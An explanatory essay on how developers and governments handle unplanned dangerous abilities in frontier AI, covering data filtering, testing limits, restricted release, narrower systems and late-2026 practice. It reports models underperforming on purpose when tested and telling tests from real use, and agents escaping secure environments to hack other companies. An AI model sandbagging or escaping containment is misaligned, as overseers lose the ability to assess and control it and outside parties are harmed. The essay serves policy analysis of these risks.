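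Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave a more careful version. They named the "unexpected capabilities problem", which is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. They had three reasons for thinking so:

- A model's average performance improves smoothly, but particular abilities can improve suddenly.
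- A general-purpose model could be good at so many tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible.
- Abilities keep changing after release, as users discover better prompts and developers connect the model to new tools or train it further.

Only the first depends on the disputed evidence about sudden jumps. Even if scoring methods explained every reported jump, testers still couldn't test every task, and users would still find prompts that nobody at the company had tried.

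Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to cover models that could have dangerous abilities, as well as those known to have them. They suggested 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a first rough threshold. Training Grok 4 took about five times that. They also suggested that developers might avoid large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. Smaller jumps would help with forecasting, because when models still perform at chance level on a task, forecasts don't reach far beyond existing models. Limiting compute alone wouldn't be enough, though, because better training methods can also produce jumps.

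The latest *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It accepts much of the factual case for restraint: new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", and developers can't give strong, quantified assurances that a model won't behave harmfully. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof, but it recommends no particular policy. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include Mythos Preview, which came later.

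### Keeping dangerous text out of training

One remedy is data filtering, or removing material from the training text to keep a model from learning an ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

Their filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms, and more than 90 percent of documents passed without further review. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove, using less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining text.

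The researchers tested the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, since a test of hazardous knowledge would be hazardous too. The models trained on filtered data scored poorly on these questions, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect withstood 300 million tokens of further training meant to undo it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, could withstand.

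This is good evidence that filtering works on a well-defined subject, but the models were weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half of the questions correctly, and guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and none of the defences the team tried, alone or combined, stopped every attack.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens from the training data weakened the models' medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and it did less damage to their other abilities. Filtering also worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered models were about as good with medical text as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.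 At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute takes about five and a half years to grow 7,000-fold.

The weakness is that a little further training can restore the ability. Marosi and Antal found that their chess models quickly learned the skills withheld from them. They also note that Rathi and Radford's models could regain the missing ability with less than 0.2 percent as many tokens as they had seen in pretraining, and that this share fell as the models got larger. The lasting ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues found need not contradict this, because their 300 million tokens were only about 0.05 percent of what their models had trained on.

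So a filter holds a larger model further back, but the larger model also needs relatively less further training to catch up. How much this matters depends on who controls the model. A company can largely prevent unwanted further training if it keeps the parameters to itself, but not once people can download them. Filtering is most needed for downloadable models, because developers can't monitor how people use them, but it is also easiest to undo on those models. It would still stop people who lack the skill, data or computing power to undo it.

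Filtering is poorly suited to unplanned abilities because someone has to decide what to remove, so it can only prevent abilities that the developer has already thought of. Even then it can fail. GPT-2 learned to translate from the scraps of French that filtering had left in its training text. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Virology, for example, is a recognisable field with its own vocabulary, but hacking is much harder to separate out because much of the text that teaches it also teaches ordinary programming, which few developers would give up.

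### Testing for abilities nobody expects

The tests developers run before release can reveal a model's abilities, but CSET points out that they generally can't rule out others, because a different prompt or tool might have drawn them out.

A simple calculation shows how much a limited test can miss. Suppose a dangerous ability shows up once in every 100,000 uses of a model. If each use is independent, the chance that it never shows up in n uses is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ:

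| Uses | Chance that the ability never shows up |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

A company that ran 10,000 varied tests would probably miss some rare abilities that the public would almost certainly run into within the first million uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said in a remark quoted by Anderljung and colleagues that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do. Even if an ability never appeared in 10,000 tests, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 cases in a million uses.

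Real testers do better than this in one way, because they can concentrate on the most likely dangers instead of sampling at random. They do worse in other ways, because the calculation assumes that a tester recognises the ability on seeing it and that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their true ability when tested. They also warn that finding no problems doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly if the searchers had little time or access.

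Looking inside the model might eventually help, since internal evidence doesn't depend entirely on what the model writes. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

Good tests also take time to build. CSET notes that researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks, even though they knew exactly which danger they were looking for. Tests can also become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview scored so well on Anthropic's existing security tests that the tests were no longer much use, so Carlini and colleagues had it look for unknown flaws in real software.

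That switch shows that testing can work even when nobody knows the answers in advance. The researchers could confirm each flaw the model found by running the program, so they didn't need to guess beforehand which flaws it would find or how. But they had to choose security as the field to test. Those tests would not have revealed an equally large jump in, say, persuading people to hand over money, which would also have been much harder to check.

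### Releasing a model to defenders first

Anthropic found Mythos Preview's security skills before releasing the model. The company responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the model first to a limited group of companies that run critical systems and to developers of open-source software, so they could fix their most important programs before similar models became widely available.

Carlini and colleagues justify this with a comparison to fuzzers, programs that feed other software random input to see whether it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, they helped attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, but think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if developers release models carelessly.

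The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how long the dangerous period will last. When Anthropic announced the project, fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found had been fully fixed. Anthropic planned to keep the details of each flaw private for no more than 135 days after reporting it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. If rivals had only kept to that trend, defenders would have had time to receive the reports and write fixes, but little time left to get everyone to install them. But GPT-5.5 was already close behind Mythos Preview on several tests.

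Governments have since adopted the same approach. According to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

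Restricted release makes sense for security because defenders can use the head start to fix vulnerabilities. It would be less useful for an ability with no obvious defence, such as designing a new pathogen, since a few months' warning wouldn't make people immune. Restricted release also depends on somebody noticing the ability beforehand, so it can't replace testing.

### Building narrower systems

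If broad training produces unplanned abilities, developers could build narrower systems. People don't worry that AlphaFold will learn to hack, for example. Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that researchers instructed to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But anyone who builds a system to judge toxicity can foresee how someone might misuse it, and Anderljung and colleagues think existing laws, or modest changes to them, could deal with people who build such systems to cause harm.

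Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international safety report, wants to limit what an AI system does without limiting what it knows. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientists could use the system in research. It could also check the actions other AI systems propose, estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking it if that chance was too high.

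The standard objection to systems like this predates the proposal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only answer. People will pay more for a program that does the job than for one that explains how to do it, and a system that can choose its own experiments may learn faster. If that is right, a Scientist AI could work as intended and still make little difference, because companies would keep building agents. Using it as a guard partly answers this objection, since a company could run it alongside an agent.

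Removing a system's goals addresses the danger that it will act on its own, but not the danger that a person will misuse its unplanned abilities. A system that understood chemistry well enough to suggest new medicines might well be able to answer questions about poisons, whether or not anyone had planned that. The builders would also have to show that training a system to give good explanations doesn't produce goals by accident.

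### Whether a controlled search is safer

Advocates of searching can answer much of this by pointing out that somebody will eventually discover what a widely used model can do, and that it's better if careful researchers do so before criminals. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports their argument. The company looked for security skills, found them and had time to warn people. If it hadn't looked, it might have released the model to everyone and learned about those skills only when victims reported attacks.

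Researchers can also report a discovery without revealing the details. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short code computed from a document. The document can't practically be recovered from the hash. Once the flaw is fixed and they release the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they already had the document when they published the hash.

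But rivals and attackers can learn from even a careful announcement that something is possible. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or beat new results within one or two years. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Models can also leak. Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its first LLaMA model on request, and within a week people had posted them on public websites.

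The conditions may not be very controlled either. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. One of the OpenAI agents' targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents are strong evidence that a dangerous ability may not stay contained even if the developer hasn't released the model.

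The Future of Life Institute's letter lists gain-of-function research among the technologies that society has paused. In the most controversial versions, scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and critics fear that it will escape or that others will copy the method. The comparison fits cultivation much better when researchers train a stronger model to see what dangerous abilities it develops than when they test a model that millions of people already use. Such testing is more like checking a river for a virus that may already be there.

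The distinction between finding a dangerous ability and creating one isn't always clear, because drawing out an ability can involve extra training or new tools that may make the model more dangerous. Still, researchers have the best case for searching models that are already in wide use or soon will be, and the weakest case for creating a more dangerous model that nobody would otherwise have built.

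### Practice in late 2026

Until recently, developers mostly held back from releasing models, not from training them. Restraint of this kind leaves companies with models that outsiders can't examine and that some of their own staff don't trust. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more capable than the public ones and proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

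Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it wouldn't stop theft or escape, and Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It would also leave a much smaller group inside the company to find the unexpected abilities that a million users might have discovered.

The Axios report is evidence of what employees believe, and it concerns control at least as much as unplanned abilities. But these employees have seen the models, and Anthropic soon slowed down a little. According to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026), the company delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by about six weeks, to January. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use significantly more capable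 models to help improve future ones.

The 2023 letter called for every lab to stop for at least six months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give testers time to look for surprises before a new model was used to help build its successor. Researchers needed much longer than that to find out whether GPT-4 helped with planning a biological attack.
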